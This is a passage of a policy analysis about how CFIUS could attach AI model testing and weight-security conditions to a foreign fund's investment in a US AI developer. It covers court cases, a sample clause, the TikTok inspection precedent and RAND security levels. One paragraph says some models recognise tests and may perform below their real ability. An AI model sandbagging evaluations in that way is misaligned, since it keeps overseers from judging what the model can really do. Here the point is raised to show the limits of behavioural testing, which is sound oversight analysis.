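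Ralls sued and won on procedural grounds. Writing for the federal appeals court in Washington, Judge Henderson (2014) held in *Ralls Corporation v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* that the President's order had taken Ralls's property, valued in the record at $6 million, without due process. Before such an order, the government must tell the company what it plans to do, show it the unclassified evidence and let it respond, but it may keep classified evidence secret.

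The court could not review the President's finding that the purchase threatened national security or the decision to prohibit it, because the statute exempts both from judicial review. A developer therefore cannot ask a judge to overrule the President on whether a foreign fund poses such a threat.

The bar on judicial review mentions only the President, so it does not expressly cover conditions set by CFIUS. In an opinion by Judge Henderson, the appeals court revived Ralls's claims against CFIUS's orders, including a claim that CFIUS had exceeded its powers, and sent them back to the lower court. The parties settled in 2015, before the lower court ruled on those claims. No court appears to have ruled on how closely a condition must relate to the deal.

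A developer that wanted such a ruling would now have to go directly to the same appeals court, which can examine classified evidence in private. The developer would have a serious argument based on the words "as a result of". Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, judges must decide for themselves what a statute means instead of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading. They would probably still defer to the committee on facts about the threat.

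But a developer that won its case could still lose the investment. If a court struck out the condition while the deal was still pending, CFIUS could conclude that the risk remained and ask the President to prohibit the deal. Courts could review little about that prohibition beyond the procedure followed. The prospect of losing the investment is probably a stronger reason for companies to accept legally doubtful conditions than the cost of a lawsuit.

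The due process protection may also be weaker for a deal that has not closed. Ralls's rights had fully vested because it had completed its purchase. The fund in the example would not yet own its shares, although the developer would already own the models affected by the condition.

### Free speech objections

Conditions on how a model behaves raise a separate objection under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to control speech. US courts have not settled when a model's output or weights count as protected speech.

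The risk varies with the duty. Limits on who may handle the weights are fairly safe, since they would apply in the same way to any valuable file. A duty to let officials test a model privately is also fairly safe, though a duty to publish the officials' conclusions could amount to compelled speech. A condition that made a model refuse lawful requests, or present the government's view of a political dispute, would be much harder to defend. A veto over public release could count as a prior restraint (a ban imposed before publication), which US courts rarely allow. Vagle's argument for building speech protections into any licensing of weights would also apply to such a veto.

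The developer's signature might not resolve the First Amendment problem. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court held that the government could not require groups to adopt a policy opposing prostitution in return for money to fight AIDS. A developer could argue by analogy that CFIUS may not require it to give up speech rights in return for clearance. The government would answer that its condition concerned security and did not restrict the developer's opinions.

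*Ralls* gives a free speech challenge some chance of being heard. Judge Henderson required clear and convincing evidence that Congress meant to exclude constitutional claims, and found no such evidence for a claim about procedure. She did not decide whether a court could hear a constitutional challenge to the content of a President's order. The lower court had dismissed Ralls's equal protection claim against the order as unreviewable, and Ralls did not appeal that point. A free speech challenge to a condition set by CFIUS would therefore have better prospects than a challenge to a presidential prohibition.

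An agency can reduce this risk by regulating the fund's access. The condition "the fund may not use a model until CAISI has tested the model's ability to assist cyberattacks" is easier to defend than "the developer must train its models not to discuss hacking", and it is more closely linked to the deal.

### Fitting continuing tests into the America First Investment Policy

A testing duty that passed the legal test could still conflict with the America First Investment Policy of February 2025, in which the White House favoured actions with an end date over "perpetual and expensive compliance obligations".

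The policy's promise to stop using open-ended agreements covers only investments from foreign adversary countries, which the memorandum lists as China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro. Its preference for finite actions applies more widely, but only "in general". The memorandum creates no rights that a company could enforce in court, so a developer could not use it to cancel a testing duty. The developer could still quote the policy in negotiations, and officials would probably take it seriously.

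The White House also has plans that depend on continuing duties. Its fast track for allied investors comes with security provisions, including a requirement to avoid partnering with US adversaries, which an investor cannot complete by a certain date. The measures CFIUS adopted in 2025 included annual reports, independent audits and approval of new data storage locations, which all continue after a deal closes. The annual figures do not separate agreements made before the February memorandum from later ones, but most of the year came after it.

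Latham & Watkins' *White House Issues America First Investment Policy* (2025) warned that the policy could lead to more prohibitions and fewer conditions in cases with significant risks. Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026) suggests instead that the committee may turn to narrower conditions or simpler letters of assurance. If a deal is prohibited, there is no agreement to carry an AI safety duty. A shift to narrower conditions or letters would favour a short, specific duty.

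An agency could probably fit evaluation access into the policy by dividing it into time-limited tasks. The agreement might require the developer to give CAISI each model for 30 days before the fund gets it. This requirement would last three years or until the fund's early access ends, whichever comes first. Each test would have a start date, a finish date and a written result. CFIUS already does something similar when it requires companies to keep supplying the government for a defined period.

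A three-year duty might cover several generations of models, but the most dangerous ones may come after it ends, and an agency could not easily extend it without the companies' agreement. Tying the duty to the fund's access would be better than a fixed term, because the tests would last as long as the risk that justified them. This link would also suit the government's statutory obligation to end outdated conditions. An unlimited right to test every future model for any danger would fit neither the policy nor the legal standard.

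### The dispute over governing by deal

Some critics think CFIUS already does too much. In *National Security Creep in Corporate Transactions* (2023), the law professors Kristen Eichensehr and Cathy Hwang use "national security creep" to mean the growing reach of security reviews into business deals. They worry about its effects on dealmaking and on courts' deference to the government on national security. Judges may trust security claims less if they see them used for ordinary economic policy.

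A general AI safety duty would be a clear case of such creep, because it would use a foreign investor's presence to regulate risks that come from the developer. It would also do so in secret. When an agency writes an ordinary regulation, it usually publishes a draft, takes comments and applies the final rule to every company in the same position. With CFIUS, however, two developers could sign agreements containing very different testing duties, and neither the public nor the other developer would know.

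Practitioners worry more that, as Dechert points out, the terms required to clear a deal may make it no longer worth doing. For the fund in the example, early access may be a large part of what it is paying for. If testing delayed that access until close to the public release, the fund might offer less money or leave. The developer might then replace it with a passive investor. The White House explicitly welcomes passive investment, and CFIUS could not review it. There would then be no foreign access to unreleased models, which is good for security, but there would also be no testing duty.

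The argument for going ahead is that a narrow tool is better than none. CFIUS already has legal powers and experienced staff, while a new AI law would need a majority in Congress. A single agreement could also show other agencies whether outside testing before early access is workable. This argument is persuasive for securing weights and testing what the fund receives, because this is CFIUS's normal work in a new industry. It is much weaker for general safety duties, and a court defeat over those duties could cast doubt on the justified conditions too.

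No published proposal appears to set out in detail how CFIUS could impose AI safety duties. Feldman and colleagues' case for government responsibility would support strong protection for weights. The nearest official policy is the White House plan to use CFIUS to keep investors linked to China out of strategic industries. The White House also wants to restrict adversaries' access to American AI talent and operations. These plans cover who may invest or gain access but don't specify how the developer must test its models.

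Congress would have to change the statute for CFIUS to cover model risk, for example by letting the committee consider dangers that foreign money makes worse. The Treasury Department (2026) asked the public in February for ideas that might lead to new legislation or regulations on foreign investment review. It was looking for ways to make reviews more efficient, but new safety duties would probably slow them down.

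## Writing an evaluation access condition, and what the TikTok case showed

In the example deal, CFIUS could probably justify testing the models that the fund will use before release. The lead agency would then have to write the duty precisely enough for a monitoring agency to check compliance. No published mitigation agreement appears to contain such a clause. The closest precedent is TikTok, where officials negotiated for more than a year over outside inspection of a recommendation algorithm that engineers kept changing. They rejected the draft, mainly because they did not trust the app's Chinese owner and doubted they could verify that it was complying.

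### Models and timing

The agency first has to decide what counts as a model. A developer may train one large model and then make dozens of versions of it, some with extra training, some with different safety filters and some connected to tools such as a web browser. If the clause covers "each new model", the developer could treat a major upgrade as an old model. If it covers every version, testers would spend their time on trivial changes. A better definition covers any version that the developer plans to give the fund before the public gets it, which also keeps the duty tied to the risk the deal creates.

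Testing has to start late enough for testers to see a nearly final version, and finish before the fund receives it. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 offers a benchmark for the length of the testing period. It sets up a voluntary scheme that covers only models with advanced cyber capabilities. The government asks participating developers for access to these models for up to 30 days before "trusted partners" get them, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). If a CFIUS clause used the same 30 days, one round of cyber testing could satisfy both the clause and the scheme.

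The clause also needs a rule for late results. Without a deadline, the testers have little reason to hurry, but if the fund gets the model automatically on day 31, the developer gains by being slow to set up access. The agency could start the 30 days only when the testers have working access, and allow itself one short extension.

### Depth of access

| What testers receive | What they can learn | Main drawback |
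|---|---|---|
| The public interface | What an ordinary user can get the model to do | Safety filters may hide dangerous abilities |
| A version with safeguards removed | What the model could do for someone who got past the filters | The developer has to guard an unusually dangerous version |
| The weights | How the model behaves after further training | A thief has one more copy to aim for |
| Training records | What went into the model, and whether it had already seen the test questions | The records contain valuable trade secrets |

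For the example deal, it matters most to test the version without safeguards. A foreign government that wanted a hacking tool would try to get around the filters, so a test with the filters on would mostly measure how well they work rather than how well the model can hack.

Testers should have at least as much access as the fund. If the fund can only send questions to a model on the developer's computers, CFIUS would struggle to show that testers need their own copy of the weights. If the fund will run the model in its own data centre, it could retrain the model there, so testers should be able to try retraining it first. They could do this on the developer's premises, which would avoid creating another copy that could be stolen.

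Full access to training records is harder to justify. A summary of the data and methods, with a right to ask follow-up questions, would probably be enough to check whether the test questions had leaked into the training data.

### Testers, results and confidentiality

The tester could be a government body, a research centre or a private firm, but it should have no financial stake in the developer or the fund. A third-party monitor, the outside firm that checks compliance with some agreements, could confirm that each test took place but might lack the skills to run one.

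The agency should also specify in advance what happens after a test result. If the clause says only that CAISI "shall evaluate" each model, the developer could still give the fund a model that had done alarmingly well at planning cyberattacks. The clause might instead bar the fund from getting any model that breaks into a realistic copy of a power company's network without human help. Thresholds for biological weapons are harder to write, because testers cannot safely try out the whole process and have to rely on partial evidence.

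Test results need more protection than the usual CFIUS confidentiality provides, because a detailed account of how a model attacked a power network would help an attacker. The developer needs the full results to fix the problem, but the fund needs to know only whether it may use the model.

### A sample clause for the example deal

A short clause might read as follows, with illustrative numbers:

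1. The developer will not give the fund any version of a model before public release until CAISI has tested that version under this clause. Public release means general availability to customers in the United States.
2. The developer will give CAISI and the monitoring agency 21 days' notice of each test, and will describe the version, its tools and its safeguards.
3. CAISI will have 30 days to test, counted from the day it has working access. The monitoring agency may extend this period once, by up to 15 days, with written reasons.
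4. The developer will give CAISI the version the fund would use, the same version without safeguards, a summary of its training, and the results of the developer's own safety tests. CAISI will work on the developer's computers and will not copy the weights.
5. If a version reaches a threshold in the annex, the developer will withhold it from the fund until a new test shows that the developer has fixed the problem. This clause does not restrict public release.
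6. The developer will submit an updated version for a 10-day re-test before giving it to the fund if the update adds more than 5% to the computing power used in training, connects the model to a new kind of tool, or weakens a safeguard. The developer may install urgent security fixes immediately and will notify CAISI within 48 hours.
7. CAISI will give full results only to the developer and to the CFIUS agencies that need them. It will tell the fund only whether the fund may use the version.
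8. This clause ends when the fund's right to early access ends. The monitoring agency will review it every year.

Notice and testing together take 51 days, or 66 with the extension. The notice period can run while the developer finishes its own work, so the fund's delay is closer to 30 days. If the fund had expected to receive models two months before the public, it would lose about half of that head start.

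The 5% trigger is the least reliable part of the clause. A small amount of extra training can sometimes make a model much better at one task, and such an update could stay below the limit. A jump in the model's score on an agreed set of cyber tasks would be a better trigger, but the developer would have to run those tasks on every update. The clause also needs to define public release carefully. Otherwise, a developer could count giving a model to a handful of customers as a public release, and then give it to the fund untested.

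### TikTok's 2022 draft agreement

TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, bought the video app Musical.ly and relaunched TikTok in the United States in 2018. CFIUS began asking about the purchase in 2019, after it had closed. In August 2020 the committee concluded that TikTok could not sufficiently reduce the risks, and President Trump ordered ByteDance to divest the assets that supported TikTok's American operation. TikTok sued, and in February 2021 the court paused the case so that the new administration and the company could look for another solution.

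The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, described the talks in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2024). TikTok counted at least 14 meetings or calls, nine written presentations, and 15 email exchanges in which the committee asked questions. It sent its last draft of a national security agreement in August 2022. The redacted text fills about 100 pages of the *Joint Appendix* (2024), which the lawyers in the case, Prelogar, Francisco and Fisher, filed with the Supreme Court.

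The draft would have put American operations under a new subsidiary, TikTok U.S. Data Security, whose key managers would have needed government approval. The draft sorted user data into three tiers. ByteDance could see protected data, such as passwords and other identifying details, only under strict protocols. TikTok could still send ByteDance anything users had made public, along with certain "excepted" data, which included some encrypted contact details. Forbes obtained a version of the draft. Tubefilter's *A leaked draft of TikTok’s U.S. government agreement shows unprecedented federal oversight* (2023) reported that the draft also let officials examine TikTok's American facilities and veto new hires on the data security team.

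ByteDance's engineers were to keep writing the source code, and the American software company Oracle would inspect it, including the code for the recommendation algorithm, which picks the videos each user sees. According to TikTok's testimony to Maryland legislators, Oracle would inspect all code entering a secure environment, and unreviewed code would not run there. Oracle would then compile the app (turn the source code into a working program) and send it to the app stores itself. CyberScoop explained that this last step was meant to ensure that users received the same code Oracle had reviewed. A second outside firm would also audit the code.

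The draft gave Oracle 180 days for its first review. It also let the government order TikTok to shut down its American platform if, for example, TikTok ran unreviewed code or broke the rules on protected data. TikTok called this power a "kill switch", while the government called it a "temporary stop".

### Why officials rejected the draft

One objection was that there was too much code to review. TikTok mentioned "millions of lines of software code" in its petition, CBS News reported. The Justice Department put the total at about 2 billion lines in its filings and said Oracle had estimated that a review would take three years. That is about six times as long as the draft allowed, and engineers would have kept changing the code during the review.

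Officials also argued that even if Oracle could check every line of code, China could exert influence through the app's commercial features in ways the code would not reveal. TikTok staff could already promote particular videos by hand, for example, and a reviewer would learn little from that tool's code about why someone will use it.

The D.C. Circuit treated other objections as more fundamental. Some American data would still have gone to China, and ByteDance executives could still have directed TikTok's American business. The government also thought it lacked the visibility and resources to monitor compliance, and so could not deter violations. Accepting the draft would therefore have meant trusting ByteDance. The *Joint Appendix* helps explain why officials were unwilling to trust it. A House resolution cites press reports that ByteDance employees had used TikTok data to monitor the locations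 of specific Americans, and Senator Mark Warner told the Senate that TikTok had a "long track record of deceit and lack of transparency".

The government considered the shutdown power too narrow because it applied only to listed violations. Officials wanted to be able to act on their own assessment of the risk, including assessments based on intelligence. They also could not have used the power until they learned of a violation, and they did not expect to learn of violations reliably.

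### TikTok's reply and the court rulings

TikTok maintained that the draft was workable and that the government had abandoned it. The company said it had already spent more than $2 billion protecting American user data, according to Fortune (2024). It also said its August 2022 draft went largely unanswered. The government pointed to the intensive talks before then. Both accounts could be accurate, because the meetings and questions the court lists do not show that officials kept negotiating after they received the final text.

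TikTok's expert said Oracle could use standard industry methods to speed up its review of the code. TikTok also argued that no earlier CFIUS agreement had contained a remedy as drastic as the shutdown power.

In April 2024, Congress passed a law that banned TikTok unless ByteDance gave up control of its American operations. The D.C. Circuit upheld the law in December 2024. It treated the dispute over the draft as a national security judgment and deferred to officials. The ruling therefore shows only that the government could reasonably decide not to rely on outside inspection of the algorithm in this case, and leaves open whether such inspection can work. The court added that giving officials a role in the daily running of a major communications platform, with the power to stop it, would raise its own free speech problems.

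The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. The passages quoted in Ballou's court filing in *Tan v. Trump* (2026) show the justices focused on China's access to user data and found the law not "substantially broader than necessary" to prevent that access. They did not need to decide whether an inspector could detect manipulation of the algorithm.

### The 2026 joint venture

President Trump postponed enforcement five times. On January 22, 2026, a new company, the TikTok USDS Joint Venture, announced that it had taken over the American business. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX each own 15%. ByteDance kept 19.9%, just under the law's 20% limit. Fortune (2026) noted that the arrangement looks much like the plan ByteDance had proposed years earlier, with ownership as the main change.

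The joint venture now has the main responsibility for checking the algorithm. In September 2025 an official said that the security provider, expected to be Oracle, would fully inspect and retrain a copy of it, The Express Tribune reported. According to the January announcement on Silver Lake's website, the joint venture retrains, tests and updates the algorithm. It also reviews the source code on an ongoing basis with help from Oracle, which is one of its owners.

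Public evidence of compliance comes mostly from the companies. Some of it predates the joint venture, because TikTok had voluntarily implemented parts of the 2022 draft. TikTok (2025) said Oracle and independent inspectors had ongoing access to its full source code. One of those inspectors, HaystackID, reports that it set up its work in May 2024 and began testing source code that September. It found vulnerabilities and says TikTok is on track to fix them, but its summary is too general to show how serious they were.

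The fullest official account of the new arrangement is *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026), a July opinion by the Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal advice within the executive branch. It concludes that the joint venture operates independently of ByteDance and that federal employees may use the app on government devices. The opinion says that outside cybersecurity experts audit the venture's security programme and that ByteDance's staff cannot directly retrieve data from the secure environment. But it takes these facts from a letter by the venture's own general counsel and mentions no government inspection. In August, the White House budget director told federal agencies that he had lifted the device ban (Vought, 2026, *Rescission of M-23-13*).

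The challengers in *Tan v. Trump* give a very different account. They are two investors in TikTok's competitors and an anonymous former employee of a ByteDance company in the United States. They allege that ByteDance still owns the algorithm and licenses it to the joint venture, that the two share software, AI models and staff, and that ByteDance employees still get aggregated data on American users. The 2024 law forbids any cooperation on operating the algorithm, so these claims are serious if true. The former employee may have direct knowledge but also claims to have lost money and a job because of the deal. In March 2026 the government said it planned to ask the court to dismiss the case.

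Outsiders have little way to tell which of the two accounts is right. PolitiFact notes that the law does not require anyone to disclose the deal's terms, and no government inspection report appears to be public.

### What carries over to AI models

Testers learn about an AI model mainly by giving it tasks and observing what it does, because nobody can read its weights as instructions. They would not have 2 billion lines of code to review. They can do useful work in 30 days because they look for a few chosen dangerous abilities.

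The question is also easier to answer than the one about TikTok. Officials in that case worried that someone might secretly adjust what 170 million Americans saw, which depends on the intentions of the people running the app. In the example deal, testers would ask whether a model can help carry out a serious cyberattack, and the answer is clear if it does so in the test. A clause that required CAISI to rule out secret political bias or a hidden backdoor would raise the same difficulty officials described with TikTok's code.

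A behavioural test that fails to find an ability does not prove the model lacks it. The testers may not have asked in the right way, or a user may later connect the model to better tools. Some models can also recognise a test, and a model could perform below its real ability or act more cautiously than in normal use. Removing the safeguards helps with deliberate caution but may not reveal hidden ability. The agency could also let testers ask the developer for extra training to draw out an ability, read the model's written reasoning, and check a sample of the fund's actual use after handover. The sample clause includes none of these, and the extra training would probably need more than 30 days.

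Frequent updates are a problem in both cases. Senator Markey's office warned the TikTok joint venture in a letter that a more thorough code review means slower updates. Delays are most harmful for security fixes, because users stay exposed until the fix is installed. The sample clause therefore lets the developer install urgent fixes before any re-test. A developer could misuse that exception by calling an ordinary upgrade a fix, so CAISI should be able to demand a re-test after receiving the notice.

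Under the TikTok draft, Oracle was to build the app itself so that nobody could swap in different code after the review. This safeguard is worth copying almost exactly, and an AI agreement can achieve it more cheaply with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a file. CAISI would record the hash of the weights it tested, and a monitor would compare it with the hash of the version the fund received. The agreement should also cover the model's standing instructions, filters and tools, because changing those can alter its behaviour even if the weights stay the same.

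The shutdown power would be much less drastic in the example deal than in TikTok's case, where using it would have taken a service away from 170 million people. Under the sample clause, the developer would only have to cut off one investor, and the public service would continue. This should make the power easier to use and to defend against a free speech claim. The agency could therefore ask for broader grounds than TikTok offered, such as a right to suspend the fund's access for 30 days based on new intelligence.

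The biggest difference is who has to be trusted. ByteDance was both the source of the risk and the company that wrote the code. In the example deal, the fund is the source of the risk, and an American developer does most of the compliance work. The developer still has commercial reasons to rush a test or describe an update as minor, but it has no obvious reason to help a foreign intelligence service. The government's rejection of the TikTok draft is therefore only weak evidence against testing in a deal like this one. It would be much stronger evidence against relying on tests if a Chinese company wanted to buy the developer outright.

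### Whether CAISI could do the testing

CAISI is the obvious candidate because it already does this kind of work and its parent department, Commerce, can serve as a monitoring agency. When it was called the US AI Safety Institute, it and its British counterpart tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release in late 2024.

It is less clear whether CAISI has enough staff. If the developer gave the fund four new versions a year, each needing a 30-day test, and six updates, each needing a 10-day re-test, one deal would require 180 days of testing a year. Two such deals would keep a team busy all year. CAISI would have to do this testing on top of its voluntary work, and to a deadline that a developer could hold it to.

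Executive Order 14409 already gives part of this work to national security agencies, which are to build a classified test of advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models meet the test's threshold. CAISI might therefore test for biological risks and rely on the NSA to test for cyber risks. The Federation of American Scientists criticises the order because the NSA director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, with no outside check. A CFIUS clause would have a similar flaw if CAISI both wrote and applied the thresholds with no outside check.

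The federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, act as independent assessors. They already have secure facilities and technical staff, and they do not depend on money from AI developers. They could also run tests when CAISI is short of staff, but they would still need a budget. A developer can pay an outside firm directly, but a federal agency generally needs permission from Congress to accept such payments.

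The committee also gained some technical staff of its own in 2025, when the Treasury set up an Office of Research and Analysis with scientists, engineers and data specialists to help investigate foreign investments. This office could help write the thresholds and interpret the results, but it seems less suited to running the tests, which require large amounts of computing power and specialists in cyberattacks and biology. The CFIUS annual report mentions "considerable staffing shortages" among member agencies during the funding lapses of 2025.

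Those lapses would affect the tests too. The sample clause does not say whether the 30 days would keep running if CAISI's staff had to stop work on day 10. Pausing the 30-day period would protect against an untested handover but could delay the fund by months. Naming one of the research centres as a substitute tester would be better, provided its contract was already funded.

Enforcement work might also harm CAISI's relationship with developers, who share unreleased models voluntarily, partly because CAISI cannot penalise them for what it finds. A developer might share less if the same testers' findings could put it in breach of a CFIUS agreement. CAISI could limit the damage by reporting only whether a model had reached a threshold and leaving compliance decisions to the monitoring agency.

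## Writing a security standard for model weights and computing sites

A security clause covers what the fund could take or access without permission, including the model weights, the developer's training methods and its computing sites, while testing covers only the models the developer intends to give the fund. The main difficulties are deciding how strong the protection must be and describing it so that a monitoring agency can still check compliance years later.

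### What the fund could reach

Model weights are files that a thief has to copy, so a developer can limit where copies exist and watch for large transfers. Training methods are harder to contain because an engineer could explain in an hour which technique made a model better, and a board observer could remember it.

The fund could abuse its right to use unreleased models by collecting millions of answers and training a rival model to imitate them, a technique called distillation. Data centres need protection because they hold the weights and because attackers can disrupt their operations. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026) warns that adversaries may target cooling systems and building-management software as well as servers, and that investors, suppliers and customers can all be sources of risk.

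The second column of this table uses measures that CFIUS listed for 2025. The third adapts them to the example deal.

| Route to the asset | Measure CFIUS already uses | Possible AI version |
|---|---|---|
| Visits by the fund's staff | Notice and approval before foreign nationals visit | A security officer approves each visitor and keeps visitors away from machines that can open the weights |
| Board papers and technical briefings | Limits on sharing technical information and on communication with the investor | The observer leaves when the board discusses training methods |
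| Shared computer systems | Segregated networks | The fund uses models through a separate system, with a cap on the number of questions |
| Staff and contractors | Access for authorised people only, approved vendors, review of outside contracts | The developer vets everyone who can copy weights, including staff at its cloud provider |
| Leased computing sites | Facilities and equipment only in the United States | Unreleased models run only at listed US sites that the fund does not own or operate |
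| Moving data | Notice to the government, which may object, before storage locations change | The developer gives 30 days' notice before sending weights to a new site |

Who owns a leased site can matter as much as where it is. A fund that owns part of the developer might also own part of the company that rents the developer computing space in Texas, and a rule that only requires sites to be in the US would allow this. Location still matters for physical safety. WilmerHale notes that drone strikes directly hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026.

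The consultancy Ankura, which audits companies under CFIUS agreements, describes several ways sensitive data can leak. Someone may log in with approved credentials, break through weak controls, or reach a server or printed document in person. An authorised user may also pass information to someone who should not have it. Separate networks do little to prevent this, so the agreement must also require access logs, training and limits on how many people can copy the weights.

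Ankura also stresses that a company must know where its sensitive data is before it can show that it controls access. A frontier developer may have copies of one model on training machines, in backups and at several cloud providers. The agreement could therefore require the developer to list every copy within, say, 90 days and to limit access until the list is complete. Compiling the list would be the kind of finite task the White House prefers, although the developer would have to keep the list current afterwards.

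### RAND's five security levels

The table lists measures but not how strong each one must be. For example, a locked door and a guarded room that two people must open together both count as access limits.

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav, Karpur and colleagues, 2024) defines five security levels that a standard could use, based on the kind of attacker a company could probably keep out.

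| Level | Attacker | Approximate effort behind one attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking organisations on ordinary operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
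| SL5 | The most capable states on their top priorities | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

In the example deal, SL3 would suit the risk that the fund bribes one of the developer's engineers. SL4 could be warranted if the threat were an intelligence service working for the fund's home government. SL5 would make sense only if a very capable state, perhaps one with ties to the fund, made stealing the weights a top priority. An agency with evidence only about the fund's own staff would struggle to justify more than SL3.

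Difficulty is another reason not to demand the highest level automatically. According to the RAND report, reaching SL5 would probably take years of work and require help from government security agencies. A developer that could not meet the standard would either refuse the deal or agree to a condition it was certain to violate.

Some of the report's more immediate advice would fit easily into an agreement. It recommends keeping weights in a few closely monitored places, giving fewer people access, planning for disloyal insiders and hiring outsiders to try to steal them. It also recommends strengthening the interfaces through which people use a model, which in the example would include the fund's connection.

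The contract term "the developer shall maintain SL4" has a serious weakness. SL4 means that a certain kind of attacker would probably fail, which nobody can observe directly. A year without a known theft may mean that the defences worked, that nobody tried, or that a spy succeeded unnoticed. RAND also does not certify companies against the levels, so the developer and the monitoring agency could each hire an expert and get different answers.

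### How the wording affects proof

Suppose two years after the deal closes, someone steals a contractor's password, copies part of an unreleased model's weights and sends it to the fund. CFIUS can punish security failures, as it did after unauthorised access to data at T-Mobile, but its case against the developer would depend heavily on the wording of the clause.

If the clause required "industry standard" security and the model weights were stolen, the agency would have to establish what that standard was on the day of the theft. Only a few companies train comparable models, and they keep many details of their security private. The developer might point to two rivals that also let contractors log in with just a password. The agency could argue that all three were careless, but it would then be asking for something better than the industry standard.

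Agencies sometimes choose broad wording on purpose. Ankura explains that broad terms help an agreement stay suitable as a company grows or changes, and let the company pick a recognised standard that suits its operations. But the company and the monitoring agency may interpret them differently, and the company may find out only when it faces a penalty. This risk is real, though Ankura has an interest in stressing it because it sells advice on avoiding it.

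A clause that named specific controls would make the case much simpler. If it required everyone able to copy weights to log in with a physical security key, the agency could prove the breach by using access records to establish that the contractor had used only a password. It would not need to know anything about rival companies.

But controls named in an agreement become outdated. Attackers may find a way around a required security key, and the developer would still be complying with the agreement. The developer might also have to keep paying for the old measure instead of buying a better one. A limit on which "employees" may open the weights might not cover an AI agent that an employee runs with the same permissions. CFIUS materially modified only four of its more than 200 agreements and conditions in 2025, so formal amendments seem to be uncommon.

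An outside benchmark avoids some of this trouble if the clause automatically adopts each new version. But the developer would then be agreeing to rules that someone else could later tighten or relax, and CFIUS would not have checked whether the new version still addressed the fund's access. The agreement could instead name one version and let the monitoring agency approve a later one.

For the example deal, the best answer is probably a short list of fixed controls, with a RAND level as the goal behind them. The fixed part might read:

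> The developer will keep weights of unreleased models only at the sites listed in the annex. Two authorised people must approve every transfer of weights between sites, and each must use a physical security key. The developer will keep a record of each transfer for five years and report any suspected unauthorised copy within 48 hours.

The agreement could add a yearly test in which an outside team tries to steal the model weights with the resources that RAND assigns to an SL3 attacker. The developer would have to fix any serious weakness within 60 days, and not doing so would be a breach. Failing the test would not be a breach, because penalizing failure would lead the developer to look for a lenient tester. The developer could propose replacing an old control in the annex at any time, and the change would take effect unless the monitoring agency objected within 30 days.

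The agreement should also define "weights" to include versions saved partway through training, compressed copies, and small add-on files that change a model's behaviour. Otherwise the developer could leave a nearly finished model on an unprotected machine without breaking the agreement. Ankura advises companies to write down how they will apply each key term and show this to the monitoring agencies. An agency that doesn't object may still disagree later, but the company and the agencies would find most of their differences before anything went wrong.

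### Microsoft and G42

The best-known security agreement attached to an international AI investment was made outside CFIUS. In April 2024 Microsoft agreed to invest $1.5 billion in G42, the Abu Dhabi AI company that was also Cerebras's main customer. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. Associated Press' *Microsoft invests $1.5 billion in Emirati AI company G42* (2024) reported that the UAE's national security adviser oversaw G42. G42 had already said it would cut ties to Chinese hardware suppliers, according to Associated Press' *Microsoft invests $1.5 billion in AI firm G42*.

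CFIUS had no role in approving the purchase because an American company, Microsoft, was buying a stake in a foreign one, G42. The two companies instead signed what they called an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, although no government was a party to it. Microsoft (2024) said they had developed it "in close consultation with both the UAE and U.S. governments" and called it the first binding agreement of its kind.

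The published terms are broad. The companies promised to apply "world-class best practices" to developing and using AI securely and responsibly, and to strengthen security and compliance across their shared infrastructure. They also promised to obey US and international rules on trade, security, responsible AI and business integrity. A monitor with only these words would struggle to prove a breach, for the same reasons as with "industry standard". Microsoft called the full agreement detailed, so the confidential text may be much more precise.

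Smith told Reuters in May 2024 that G42 would have to check who was using the data centres and keep Chinese companies from training AI models there. He said Microsoft was also considering separate, restricted areas inside data centres for advanced chips and model weights. He added that if G42 broke its promises, Microsoft could seek financial penalties through arbitration in London rather than relying on UAE courts.

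That remedy belongs to Microsoft, which is also G42's shareholder and business partner. Microsoft may therefore hesitate to accuse G42 publicly or to claim damages that would reduce the value of its own investment. The US government's leverage came from its power to refuse or delay the chip export licences that the partnership needed. No inspection report, penalty or arbitration under the agreement appears to be public. G42 may have complied fully, or the companies may have settled any problems in private.

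The partnership grew over the next two years. In November 2025 Microsoft said the Commerce Department had licensed it to ship chips with the combined computing power of about 60,000 Nvidia A100s to the UAE. That month the department also authorised G42 to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, subject to security and reporting requirements.

In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the Commerce agency that runs export controls, moved the UAE into a more favoured group of countries. G42 and its subsidiary Core42 can now receive advanced chips without a licence, but the approval is temporary. Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) reports that it depends on both companies becoming US companies by April 10, 2027, while Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status* gives April 6 as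 the expiry date.

Becoming a US company would not necessarily free G42 from investment review. If the same Emirati owners still controlled it, CFIUS would treat it as a foreign person when it bought into an American developer. The chip approval does not cover UAE state-owned corporations, according to Skadden. So an Emirati version of the fund in the example would probably still need a licence for advanced chips, even though the July rule removed the UAE from group D:4.

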